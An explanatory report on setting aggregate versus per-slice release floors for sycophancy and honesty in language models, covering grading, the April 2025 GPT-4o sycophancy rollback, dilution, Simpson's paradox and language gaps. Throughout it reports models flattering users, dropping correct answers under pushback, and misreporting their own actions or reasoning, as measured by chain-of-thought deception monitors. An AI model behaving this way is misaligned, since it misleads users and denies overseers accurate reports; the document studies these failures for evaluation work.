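# Aggregate and Per-Slice Floors for Sycophancy and Honesty in AI Model Releases

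## What a behavioral floor is and what it is applied to

A behavioral floor is a minimum standard of behavior that an AI model must meet before its developer releases it. The models here are large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers update these models often, and every update forces a release decision: keep the current model, which people already use, or replace it with the candidate, the update under consideration. A floor settles part of that decision in advance. Suppose a developer requires that at most 10% of replies be sycophantic. A candidate that comes in at 12% does not go out, however much better it has become at mathematics. (A limit of 10% on bad replies is a floor of 90% on acceptable ones, which is why "floor" fits a number that has to stay low.)

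Sycophancy means flattering people or agreeing with them when the merits don't support it. For example, a sycophantic assistant might tell someone who plans to quit a job tomorrow with nothing lined up that the plan is brave. Honesty is a broader category in which developers group several failures, including stating false facts, misreporting what the model itself did, and asserting under pressure something the model otherwise treats as false.

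A developer can apply a floor to the average over all test conversations (an aggregate floor) or to each slice separately (a per-slice floor). A slice is a defined part of the test conversations, such as one language, subject, user group or conversation type. The same candidate model can pass one kind of floor and fail the other.

### From conversations to a rate

To produce a rate, a developer collects conversations, has the model write replies, and has a grader label each reply acceptable or unacceptable. The rate is the number of replies labeled unacceptable divided by the total number of replies. The grader can be a person but is usually a language model, because people can't read tens of thousands of conversations before every update, and having them read real users' chats raises privacy problems.

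Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a typical example of a sycophancy rate. Anthropic sampled a million conversations, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and used a classifier to find the roughly 38,000 in which someone wanted advice about their own life. An automatic grader then checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It labeled 9% of these conversations, around 3,400, as sycophantic. Anthropic checked a small subset of the grading results by hand and warned that its graders may miscategorize conversations. Because the 9% reflects one model's labels under one set of instructions, stricter instructions would have produced a different rate from the same conversations.

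A deception rate is harder to measure, because a reply can look fine and still misreport how the model reached it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report it published with the model, defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or its actions. OpenAI ran a monitor over the chain of thought, the working that the model writes out before it answers, in conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 2.1% of replies from gpt-5-thinking, compared with 4.8% from its predecessor, o3. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision (the share of flags that are right) at 81% and its recall (the share of real cases it catches) at 84%. If those figures held on live traffic, the monitor would flag 21 of every 1,000 gpt-5-thinking replies, about 17 of them correctly, and miss about 3 deceptive ones, so the true total would be about 20. The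 wrong flags and missed cases nearly cancel here, but they may not elsewhere, because OpenAI estimated precision on an internal test set, and precision drops when the behavior is rarer than it was in the test.

Some graders are designed to err in one direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a rate of 0.18% for training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done, but Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases. This rate therefore can't be compared with OpenAI's 2.1% to determine whose model lies more.

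False claims look easier to count because they can be checked against facts, but a floor on them also rewards a model for declining to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of questions wrongly and gpt-5-main, the faster model in the same release, 47%. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini and the older o4-mini got similar shares right, 22% and 24%. But o4-mini answered 75% wrongly and gpt-5-thinking-mini only 26%, because gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half. A developer who sets a floor on false claims probably also wants to limit unnecessary refusals.

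The result also depends on whether a floor is applied to individual claims or to whole replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on conversations users had flagged for factual errors, the new model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 made more claims per reply, so each reply had more chances to contain an error. The update would therefore have shown a much larger improvement against a floor on claims than against a floor on replies.

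The choice of prompts also affects how strict a limit is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of coding deception, meaning false statements in the model's final message about completed actions, tool access or verification. OpenAI selected those tasks to elicit dishonesty and does not expect the rates to match real use. A model that just meets "at most 10%" on such a test would probably misbehave in well under 10% of ordinary conversations, so the same limit is stricter on the test than on everyday use. To estimate behavior in ordinary conversations before a release, OpenAI took de-identified chats with the then-current GPT-5.4 Thinking, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply in each, and labeled the results automatically. This is about as close as a developer can get to measuring a model on traffic it has not yet served, but the estimates are still rough. When OpenAI ran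 the same procedure with GPT-5.4 Thinking itself, the rates did not match those in the model's real conversations, sometimes by a significant margin.

### Absolute standards and comparisons with the current model

"At most 10%" is an absolute standard. A developer can instead compare the candidate with the current model. Under a no-regression rule, the developer makes this comparison on each slice and allows the candidate to be worse by no more than a stated margin. The rule is meant to catch localized regressions, where behavior gets worse in one or a few slices and holds steady elsewhere.

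Developers judge a model both against a set standard and against an earlier model. OpenAI wrote that it tests GPT-6 Astra without outside safeguards to make sure the underlying behavior meets its "safety bar", and it reported the scores next to those of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons are often easier to trust, because unusually hard prompts or an unusually strict grader lower both models' scores. Anthropic's behavioral audit for the Mythos 5.1 release put the model through about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a judge model scored each transcript on several dozen traits, including sycophancy. Anthropic cautioned that the absolute scores partly reflect which scenarios its staff wrote and are valuable mainly for comparing models.

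Measurement errors may not affect two models equally, though. OpenAI found more apparent fabrication of facts in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4 Thinking, and suspected that its de-identification process was causing false alarms that affected the two models differently.

A comparison with an earlier model also doesn't show whether the behavior is good enough. OpenAI reported that in early live tests of gpt-5-main, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, relative to the latest GPT-4o. Under a 10% limit, a 69% fall would be enough from a starting rate of 30%, which would drop to about 9%, but not from 60%, which would drop to about 19%. A rule that allows the rate to rise by one percentage point per update would also let it go from 6% to 11% in five updates. An absolute floor set at 10% would let a model go from 2% to 9% in a single update, but a developer can require both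 the floor and a limit on the change from the previous model.

Whichever yardstick the developer picks, the rule will sometimes make the wrong decision because it relies on a sample and an imperfect grader. It can stop a candidate that meets the standard (a false block) or release one that falls below the standard somewhere it should not (a false pass).

### Which conversations count, and for how much

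An aggregate floor needs a single number, and there is more than one way to get it. The usual choice weights each slice by its share of real use, its traffic weight. With k slices, weights w that add up to 1, and a sycophancy rate r in each slice, the usage-weighted average is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

The alternative counts all slices equally:

E = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k

Suppose an assistant gets 90% of its traffic in English, where its sycophancy rate is 6%, and 10% in Portuguese, where the rate is 20%. Its usage-weighted average is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 20% = 7.4%, and its equally weighted average is 13%. Under a 10% limit, it passes if the average is weighted by usage but fails if the languages are weighted equally.

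Real traffic is uneven enough for this to matter. Anthropic sorted its guidance conversations into nine topics. Health and wellness made up 27% of them, careers 26%, relationships 12%, and personal finance 11%. The other five topics, which included parenting and legal questions, made up about a quarter combined. If all nine topics were weighted equally, those five would carry 56% of the weight.

R describes the conversation a user is likely to have, and it doesn't change if someone splits a slice in two. Splitting Portuguese into Brazilian and European would double the language's weight in E, but E keeps small slices from being lost in the average. Many published averages are neither R nor E, because their weights come from how someone built the test. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, in which the outside group Apollo Research tested the model for deception, averages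 rates of covert action across 24 test environments without accounting for how often users encounter anything like each one.

A per-slice floor needs no weights, because each slice's r must meet the limit on its own. It is also stricter than an aggregate floor with the same limit. If every slice is at or below 10%, any weighted average of them is too, so the choice between the two rules matters only for candidates that pass on average but fail on at least one slice.

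### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known release failure of this sort involved no floor. On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. OpenAI's first statement on the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Its fuller account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the updated model flattered users, validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation) late that night, and on Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

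OpenAI had put the update through a fairly elaborate review. It ran offline evaluations, which are fixed test sets, for mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harms by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. Finally, it gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

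The offline results looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they weren't specifically checking for sycophancy, and several were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the positive results and launched the model, which it later said was the wrong decision.

Part of the problem was that the numbers measured users' approval, which the model had also been trained to win. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training as a new reward signal, and people tend to favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Another possible cause was the system message the update launched with, which had unintended effects,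 according to a remark by OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

In its May account, OpenAI promised to treat behavior issues, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It would do so based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process.

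OpenAI had to add deployment evaluations for sycophancy because it had none, overall or by slice. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a developer needs a floor on sycophancy, but it does not by itself show that the floor should be per slice. An aggregate floor might well have been enough, since the change was plain to the company within two days of ordinary use. Breaking down the existing approval ratings by language would not have helped much, because they would still have measured approval rather than sycophancy. The episode comes closest to supporting slices in OpenAI's admission that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus, and that its A/B tests lacked the detail to show how the model was doing on sycophancy. But the company published no sycophancy rates for the April update, so nobody outside can check whether the damage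 was concentrated in personal advice.

OpenAI's commitment named the behaviors that could block a launch but set no limit for any of them and didn't specify which conversations to measure them over. It also gave no rule for a candidate model whose sycophancy rate is acceptable across all of ChatGPT but much too high in Portuguese, or among people asking whether to leave a marriage.

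## How an average hides a local failure

Anthropic's study of personal guidance, the source of the 9% sycophancy rate in the previous section, also broke that rate down by topic. Among its 37,657 guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude would pass a 10% floor on the overall rate, but it would fail on at least two topics if the same floor applied to each topic separately.

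Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they contribute 0.12 × 25% = 3 of the 9 percentage points. The other 88% of conversations contribute the remaining 6 points, so their average rate is 6 / 0.88, or about 6.8%. Spirituality had a higher rate than relationships but produced fewer sycophantic conversations, so it made up at most about 8% of all conversations.

Anthropic looked for what made Claude more sycophantic in relationship conversations. Users pushed back in 21% of them, compared with an average of 15% in other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But unless pushback has a much stronger effect in relationship conversations than elsewhere, it explains very little of the gap between relationships and everything else, which is about 18 points. Six more conversations with pushback per hundred, with a sycophancy rate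 nine points higher, would add about half a point. Anthropic attributes the gap to pushback combined with one-sided accounts. For example, Claude often agreed outright that the absent partner was in the wrong, or helped someone read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness.

Anthropic then built synthetic relationship conversations around the ways people push back, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or supplying a flood of one-sided detail. In training, Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded them against the company's constitution, its written guide to Claude's behavior. To test the new models, Anthropic used real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. It gave each new model part of such a conversation as if that model had written the earlier replies. This made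 the test harder, because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it also improved on guidance as a whole.

The study can't show how much of this improvement came from the new training data, because much else changed between the two models and Anthropic had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without that data for comparison. Two other limitations are that the grader was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that Claude's users aren't a representative sample of the population. The stress-test rates can't go into the 9% average, because Anthropic chose those conversations for having gone wrong before. But if the rate in ordinary relationship conversations had also halved, from 25% to 12.5%, the average would have fallen by only 1.5 points, to 7.5%.

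### Dilution

When one slice changes and the others hold steady, the average moves by the slice's weight times the change:

ΔR = w × Δr

Suppose a slice has 1% of the traffic, and an update raises its sycophancy rate from 10% to 40%. The average rises by 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 points, say from 9% to 9.3%, and the candidate still passes a 10% floor. It would pass even if every reply in the slice became sycophantic, because the average would then reach only 9.9%.

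A developer who compares the candidate with the current model has some chance of noticing the 0.3 points, but telling them apart from noise takes an enormous sample. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, counting alarms in both directions (a two-sided 5% test). For two rates that are both close to p and differ by d, the number of conversations needed from each model is about

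n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false alarms and the 0.84 to the 80% power. With p = 0.09 and d = 0.003, n comes to roughly 143,000 conversations per model. Inside the slice, the difference is 30 points instead of 0.3, and the required number falls with the square of the difference. About 32 conversations per model are enough there. (This last figure comes from a fuller version of the formula, since 10% and 40% are too far apart to share one value of p.)

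The developer can get those 32 conversations without targeting the slice, because a random sample of 3,200 would contain about that many. A sample of 143,000 would contain about 1,430, far more than the developer needs to see the damage, but the average combines them with more than 141,000 conversations in which nothing changed. Two samples the size of Anthropic's, one for each model, would give only about a 30% chance of detecting the 0.3-point rise in the average. The figure of 32 assumes that the developer already knows which slice to check.

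Dilution hides strengths as well. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) examined a leaderboard that ranks models by how often their answers win head-to-head comparisons. In mathematics, the model minimax-m1 had 138 wins and 30 losses, but math tasks were a small part of the data, so this strength counted for little in the overall ranking. In data processing and analysis, three Claude models ranked in the top five, although none of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20.

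*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes a similar problem with usage at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that before the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, his team had focused on average and median usage and missed cases where usage was far higher.

### Gains that offset losses

Even a slice large enough to noticeably move the average can get worse undetected if other slices improve at the same time. Suppose an update raised Claude's sycophancy rate in relationship guidance from 25% to 40%, adding 1.8 points to the average. If the same update lowered the rate in all other guidance from 6.8% to 4.8%, that would subtract about 1.8 points, and the average would stay at 9%.

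Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) found in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* that training can produce this pattern in social bias. They trained three small open models to avoid gender bias, using multiple-choice questions from the BBQ benchmark, and then tested them on nine attributes, including age, religion and physical appearance. Half of the BBQ questions are ambiguous, meaning the text doesn't contain enough information to answer and the correct choice is "unknown" or something similar. The other half include the missing information. After training, overall average accuracy rose by 14.5% in Mistral 7B, 7.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Average accuracy on the ambiguous half also rose in all three. But accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell in all three models, and each drop was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Llama also got worse on ambiguous questions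 about sexual orientation and disability.

A floor for each attribute would not have caught the decline in accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance. Every model's overall accuracy on physical appearance rose, because gains on the clear questions outweighed losses on the ambiguous ones. The decline shows up only when the results are split by both attribute and ambiguity.

Targeted training doesn't always have this side effect. Anthropic trained on relationship scenarios and reported that the improvement extended to other kinds of guidance. But the significant improvements it reported were for relationships and for guidance overall, so a small topic could still have gotten worse.

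The evidence of offsetting is weaker for sycophancy itself. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight versions of Google's Gemini on 350 prompts written to elicit sycophancy, and scored the replies from 1 (neutral) to 5 (sycophantic). Each version answered under three conditions: with no special instructions, with a short instruction to put truth ahead of agreement, and with an elaborate checking procedure. Across all prompts and conditions, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview averaged 1.42 and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43. But when users demanded praise for their intellect or abilities and the model had no special instructions, the newer model scored 3.19 and the older one 2.77.

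Part of the offsetting in Keough's data was between conditions. Without special instructions, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest average of all eight versions, so Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview must have caught up by doing better when instructed to resist. A company that deployed the newer model without such an instruction would get more sycophancy than the overall averages suggest. But the difference on praise-seeking prompts may be due to chance. Keough's margin of error for that category is about 0.15 points with all eight versions pooled, which implies a margin of roughly 0.6 points for the difference between two versions. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview was also the main judge, so it graded its own replies.

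The kind of sycophancy can also change while the total stays the same. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models can have equal sycophancy scores even though one seeks approval and the other avoids conflict, and that the same fix may not work for both.

### Changes in the mix of conversations

The average can also change when the model's behavior doesn't, because people start asking about different things. Suppose Claude's rates stay at 25% for relationships and 6.8% for all other guidance, but relationships grow from 12% to 20% of guidance conversations. The average rises from 9% to 10.4%, so the same model that passed a 10% floor now fails it.

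The mix of prompts shifts over time. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analyzed 68,000 prompts from two public collections of chatbot use. They found that people increasingly treated models as all-knowing authorities on subjective personal questions from 2023 to 2026, and that younger users did so more.

The mix also differs between products. About 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, according to an internal document that an OpenAI employee shared with *The New York Times*, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems (Faisal, 2026, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*). This category is broader than Anthropic's, but if relationships made up 45% of guidance conversations with Claude, the same two rates would give an average of about 15% instead of 9%.

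If the mix differs between the two models in a comparison, the average can even favor the wrong one. This is Simpson's paradox: a difference between two totals reverses inside every group that makes them up. Here is an invented example with 1,000 conversations per model, showing how many were sycophantic:

| Conversations | Current model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 80 of 400 (20%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
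| Everything else | 30 of 600 (5%) | 63 of 900 (7%) |
| Total | 110 of 1,000 (11%) | 88 of 1,000 (8.8%) |

The candidate is worse in both slices, but its average is better because it had far fewer relationship conversations. Under a 10% aggregate floor, the current model would fail and the candidate would pass.

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), which tests language models on statistical pitfalls, gives a medical example of the same pattern, in which a drug looks beneficial overall but harms patients in each age group. The paradox can also make the better option look worse. In an example from *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), one university department admits a smaller share of applicants than another overall, but a larger share of both the science and technology applicants and the humanities applicants. A developer who relied on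 the average in such a case would block an update that was better in every slice.

The remedy is to compare both models on the same mix of conversations. With the current model's 40% share of relationship conversations, the candidate's average would be 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 7% = 14.2%, clearly worse than 11%. When OpenAI has the candidate and the current model each rewrite the last reply in the same existing chats, the mix is identical. An A/B test with randomly assigned users starts from the same mix, but the models may then change it. For example, people who get warmer replies may come back with more personal questions.

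Holding the mix fixed prevents Simpson's paradox but not dilution or offsetting. Paraschou and colleagues connect their results with the paradox, but their test had equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions before and after training, so the mix can't explain the hidden decline. Changes within a slice can still affect a per-slice floor, though changes in the mix between slices can't. For example, the rate for relationship questions could rise only because more of the people asking them push back.

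### Gains and losses on individual test items

Gains and losses on individual test questions can also cancel out. To measure how often this happens, Xu and Wu compared three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as a business would encounter them when switching its software from one to the next. Between July 30 and August 13, 2026, they put 900 questions to each model 50 times, for a total of 135,000 replies. The questions came from three public benchmarks: 500 from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), 100 from Omni-MATH hard (olympiad mathematics) and 300 from IFBench (following precise instructions). They kept every setting except the model the same.

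Fifty replies per question make it possible to estimate how often a model gets each question right. Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably improved or regressed if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after a correction for testing many questions. To check how many changes noise alone would produce, they shuffled the replies between the two models 1,000 times and repeated the procedure each time. For every comparison, the procedure found no reliable changes in at least 95% of the shuffles.

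With three possible switches (including the direct one from GPT-5.4 to Sol) and three benchmarks, there were nine comparisons. All nine contained both reliable improvements and reliable regressions. The six for consecutive versions came out as follows:

| Switch | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Questions improved | Questions regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
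| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

On IFBench, for instance, the first switch raised the average by 1.9 points, but results on about one question in five got reliably better or worse. A business that looked only at the average would see a small gain, even if its product depended on the kind of instruction that GPT-5.5 now followed less often.

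Asking each question once would have been a poor way to find these regressions. Xu and Wu randomly drew one of each model's 50 replies to each question. Across the nine comparisons, the answer went from correct to incorrect in only 87 of the 202 cases of reliable regression. About half of the 175 such flips occurred where there was no reliable regression.

The drop on IFBench from GPT-5.5 to Sol also had a narrow cause. The average fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 under looser scoring, which forgives differences in surface format, so almost all of the loss came from failing to match the requested format exactly. This matters a great deal when software has to read the replies automatically, and much less when a person reads them.

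These results may overstate how much an ordinary update changes. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with many questions that the models got right only some of the time, because improvements and regressions can't show up on a question that every model always gets right. Of the questions they screened, 21 of 30 from Omni-MATH fit this description, but only 2 of 30 from MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test. They also studied only one company's models and did not measure sycophancy or honesty. A similar study of sycophancy would give both models the same personal dilemmas many times and compare how often each model was sycophantic on each dilemma.

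Regressions on single questions matter for a per-slice floor only if they cluster in a slice. Xu and Wu's breakdown of SuperGPQA by subject shows some clustering. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the overall score rose by 2.3 points, but the score on the 57 medical questions fell from 71.3% to 68.1%. With fifty replies per question, this result is fairly precise for those 57 questions, but it is a weak guide to medicine in general. The law score rose by 24 points and the military science score fell by 27.5, but these subjects had only six and four questions respectively. If regressions are scattered across subjects, along with as many improvements, every slice can pass its floor while many questions get worse answers than before. A developer has to compare the two models prompt by prompt to find those questions.

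## How sycophancy and honesty differ by language and user

Separate floors make sense only if slices differ by more than noise. Claude's results differ that much between the topics people ask about, and several studies from 2026 found gaps of comparable size between languages. The evidence on differences between users is patchier, and it is much stronger for the effect of what an assistant remembers about a person than for the effect of the person's group.

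### A test in 38 languages

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of languages. It tests six open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters and sorts 38 languages into three tiers. The high-resource tier has 19 languages with plenty of training text, such as Spanish, Chinese and Arabic, and the low-resource tier has 14, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. The remaining five (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia) hardly appear in the data used to train models to follow instructions.

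The prompts covered 33 topics, from diet to illegal activities, with 150 prompts per topic in each language, or 188,100 per model. In a typical prompt, someone who has started eating only meat asks whether plants aren't mostly toxic anyway. The researchers wrote two fixed replies to each prompt, one that agrees and one that disagrees or refuses, and used translation models to translate the prompts and replies into the other languages.

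The tested models never wrote a reply. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so a researcher with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to produce any given text. For a reply of N tokens, Shah and colleagues computed the average log-probability per token:

S = (1/N) × Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

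They counted the model as sycophantic on a prompt if the agreeing reply had the higher S. Averaging over tokens keeps a reply from losing just because it is longer. These are the resulting sycophancy rates:

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Least-covered | Gap, high to least-covered (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% | 11.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% | 13.1 |
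| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% | 18.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 18.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 29.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% | 36.4 |

Gemma 3 was barely worse in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and Sarvam-M was slightly better, although Shah and colleagues call the effect universal. Most of the low-resource languages are spoken in India, and the researchers credit the two models' training data and their tokenizers (the components that split text into tokens), which handle Indian scripts efficiently. Neither advantage extended to the least-covered languages.

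The topic made little difference to the gap. In four of the models, the gap for safety-critical topics was within 2.5 points of the gap for neutral ones. A developer who found this pattern would want a floor for each language but probably wouldn't need one for every combination of language and topic.

These percentages come from forced choices between two replies, so they don't measure how often users would see sycophantic ones. A model that prefers the agreeing reply might write something quite different when answering freely. It might also resist at first and give in after a few more messages, which a single forced choice wouldn't show.

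The rates for the least-covered languages may also partly reflect guessing. A model that picked at random would choose the agreeing reply 50% of the time, and Aya Expanse, Mistral and Sarvam-M chose it 55% to 57%. Their rates may have risen because they could no longer tell the two replies apart, rather than because they became more sycophantic. Guessing can't explain why several models preferred the agreeing reply on more than 70% of safety-critical prompts in languages like Khmer and Lao. But agreeing replies often repeat the user's words, and a model may give repeated words a high probability even in a language it barely knows.

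Shah and colleagues had a good reason to use a forced choice, because a grader reading garbled Lao can't easily tell agreement from incompetence. But the method requires probabilities that companies don't release for proprietary models, so the study covered only open ones. All six are much weaker than current models such as GPT-6 Astra, so the table is poor evidence of how large the gaps are in the assistants most people use.

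### Differences among well-covered languages

A single floor for all high-resource languages would also hide a lot. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, tested six languages that all belong to Shah and colleagues' top tier. They took 353 opinions from tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change and feminism, attributed each one to a friend of the user, and asked three small models from 2024 for their stance. GPT-4o labeled the replies as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral. The share that agreed varied widely:

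| Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21% | 45% | 36% |
| Chinese | 8% | 18% | 43% |
| English | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| French | 12% | 18% | 43% |
| Portuguese | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| Spanish | 4% | 25% | 35% |

Gemini agreed with 35% of the opinions in Spanish and 2% in Portuguese. A slice that combined these two closely related languages would show 18%, which is far from either rate.

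Aldahlawi and colleagues also counted the opinions that a model agreed with in exactly one language: 10% for Claude, 31% for Gemini and 33% for GPT-4o mini. Chance alone can produce many such cases. A model that agreed at random with 15% of opinions in each of six languages would agree with about 40% of opinions in exactly one language (6 × 0.15 × 0.85⁵). The concentration of cases in particular languages is better evidence that language affects agreement. Arabic accounted for 74 of GPT-4o mini's 118 cases and 28 of Claude's 35, while Chinese accounted for 51 of Gemini's 109.

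This is evidence of inconsistency more than of sycophancy. Nobody scored the opinions for truth, so a reply endorsing equal rights for men and women counted the same as one endorsing a baseless claim. There was also less reason to flatter, because the opinion was a friend's. Human annotators checked GPT-4o's labels only in English and Arabic.

In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) used factual questions instead, which let them distinguish a model giving in from a model not knowing the answer. They gave each model 100 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and 100 from GlobalMMLU (academic subjects), in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. After the model answered, they challenged it by declaring the answer incorrect, mentioning that most people disagreed, expressing doubt, or making an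 emotional appeal. None of the challenges suggested a different answer.

They used "true sycophancy" only for cases in which the model abandoned a correct first answer, and "uninformed deference" for cases in which it changed a wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in about 65% of TruthfulQA trials, and in 41% of all trials it changed an answer that was wrong. Across the three models tested, 40% to 45% of changes from a wrong answer were to the correct one. A floor based on all changed answers would therefore count many corrections as failures.

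When challenged on TruthfulQA, Qwen 2.5 7B abandoned 64% of its correct answers in English but only 10% in Japanese, although it answered more questions correctly in English (70% against 60%). Llama abandoned correct answers most often in Russian. GPT-5.4 mini, the strongest of the three models, abandoned an average of 21% on TruthfulQA and 23% on GlobalMMLU. Its rate was highest in English on TruthfulQA (26%) and in Japanese on GlobalMMLU (30%). These rates are less precise than the published margins of 4 to 5 points suggest, because the margins treat four challenges to the same question as independent evidence.

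Sycophancy in a weak language can be reduced. When Pokharel and Agrawal told the models to reason briefly in English before their final answer, true sycophancy fell by 16 to 34 points, depending on the model and the question set.

All three studies found that language affects the result and that the worst language depends on the model. Their English results conflict, since Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed least with the friends' opinions in English, but Qwen gave in most to challenges. Shah and colleagues also tested Qwen and found much lower rates in high-resource languages than in the others. This is consistent with Qwen's poor English result, because Pokharel and Agrawal tested only high-resource languages.

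The studies also measured different behaviors, which may have different causes: preferring an agreeable text, endorsing a friend's opinion and dropping a correct answer. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a problem across the field, where researchers use "sycophancy" for anything from accepting false claims to excessive praise. A developer who wants a floor for each language has to choose the behavior first, since the choice may determine which languages fail.

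None of the three studies measured true sycophancy in the languages with the least training data. A developer would want that measurement for Khmer or Lao, because a model that gives in to the user needs different training from one that doesn't understand the question.

Stronger models can have very small accuracy gaps between English and languages outside the top tier. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) compared four models on 433 engineering questions in English and Persian, a low-resource language in Shah and colleagues' scheme. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.2 points higher in Persian, and Grok 4 scored 2.5 points higher in English. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the test could not reliably detect gaps smaller than about 5 or 6 points. Each model also got 14% to 20% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the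 other. A floor for Persian would not reveal these inconsistencies, because they mostly cancel out in the overall score.

### What an assistant remembers about a user

Many assistants store notes about their users and add them to later conversations. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects sycophancy. They had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks and summarized each student's chats in a memory profile. They then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, taken from Reddit posts by people who other Reddit users thought had behaved badly. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not hint that the user had done something wrong.

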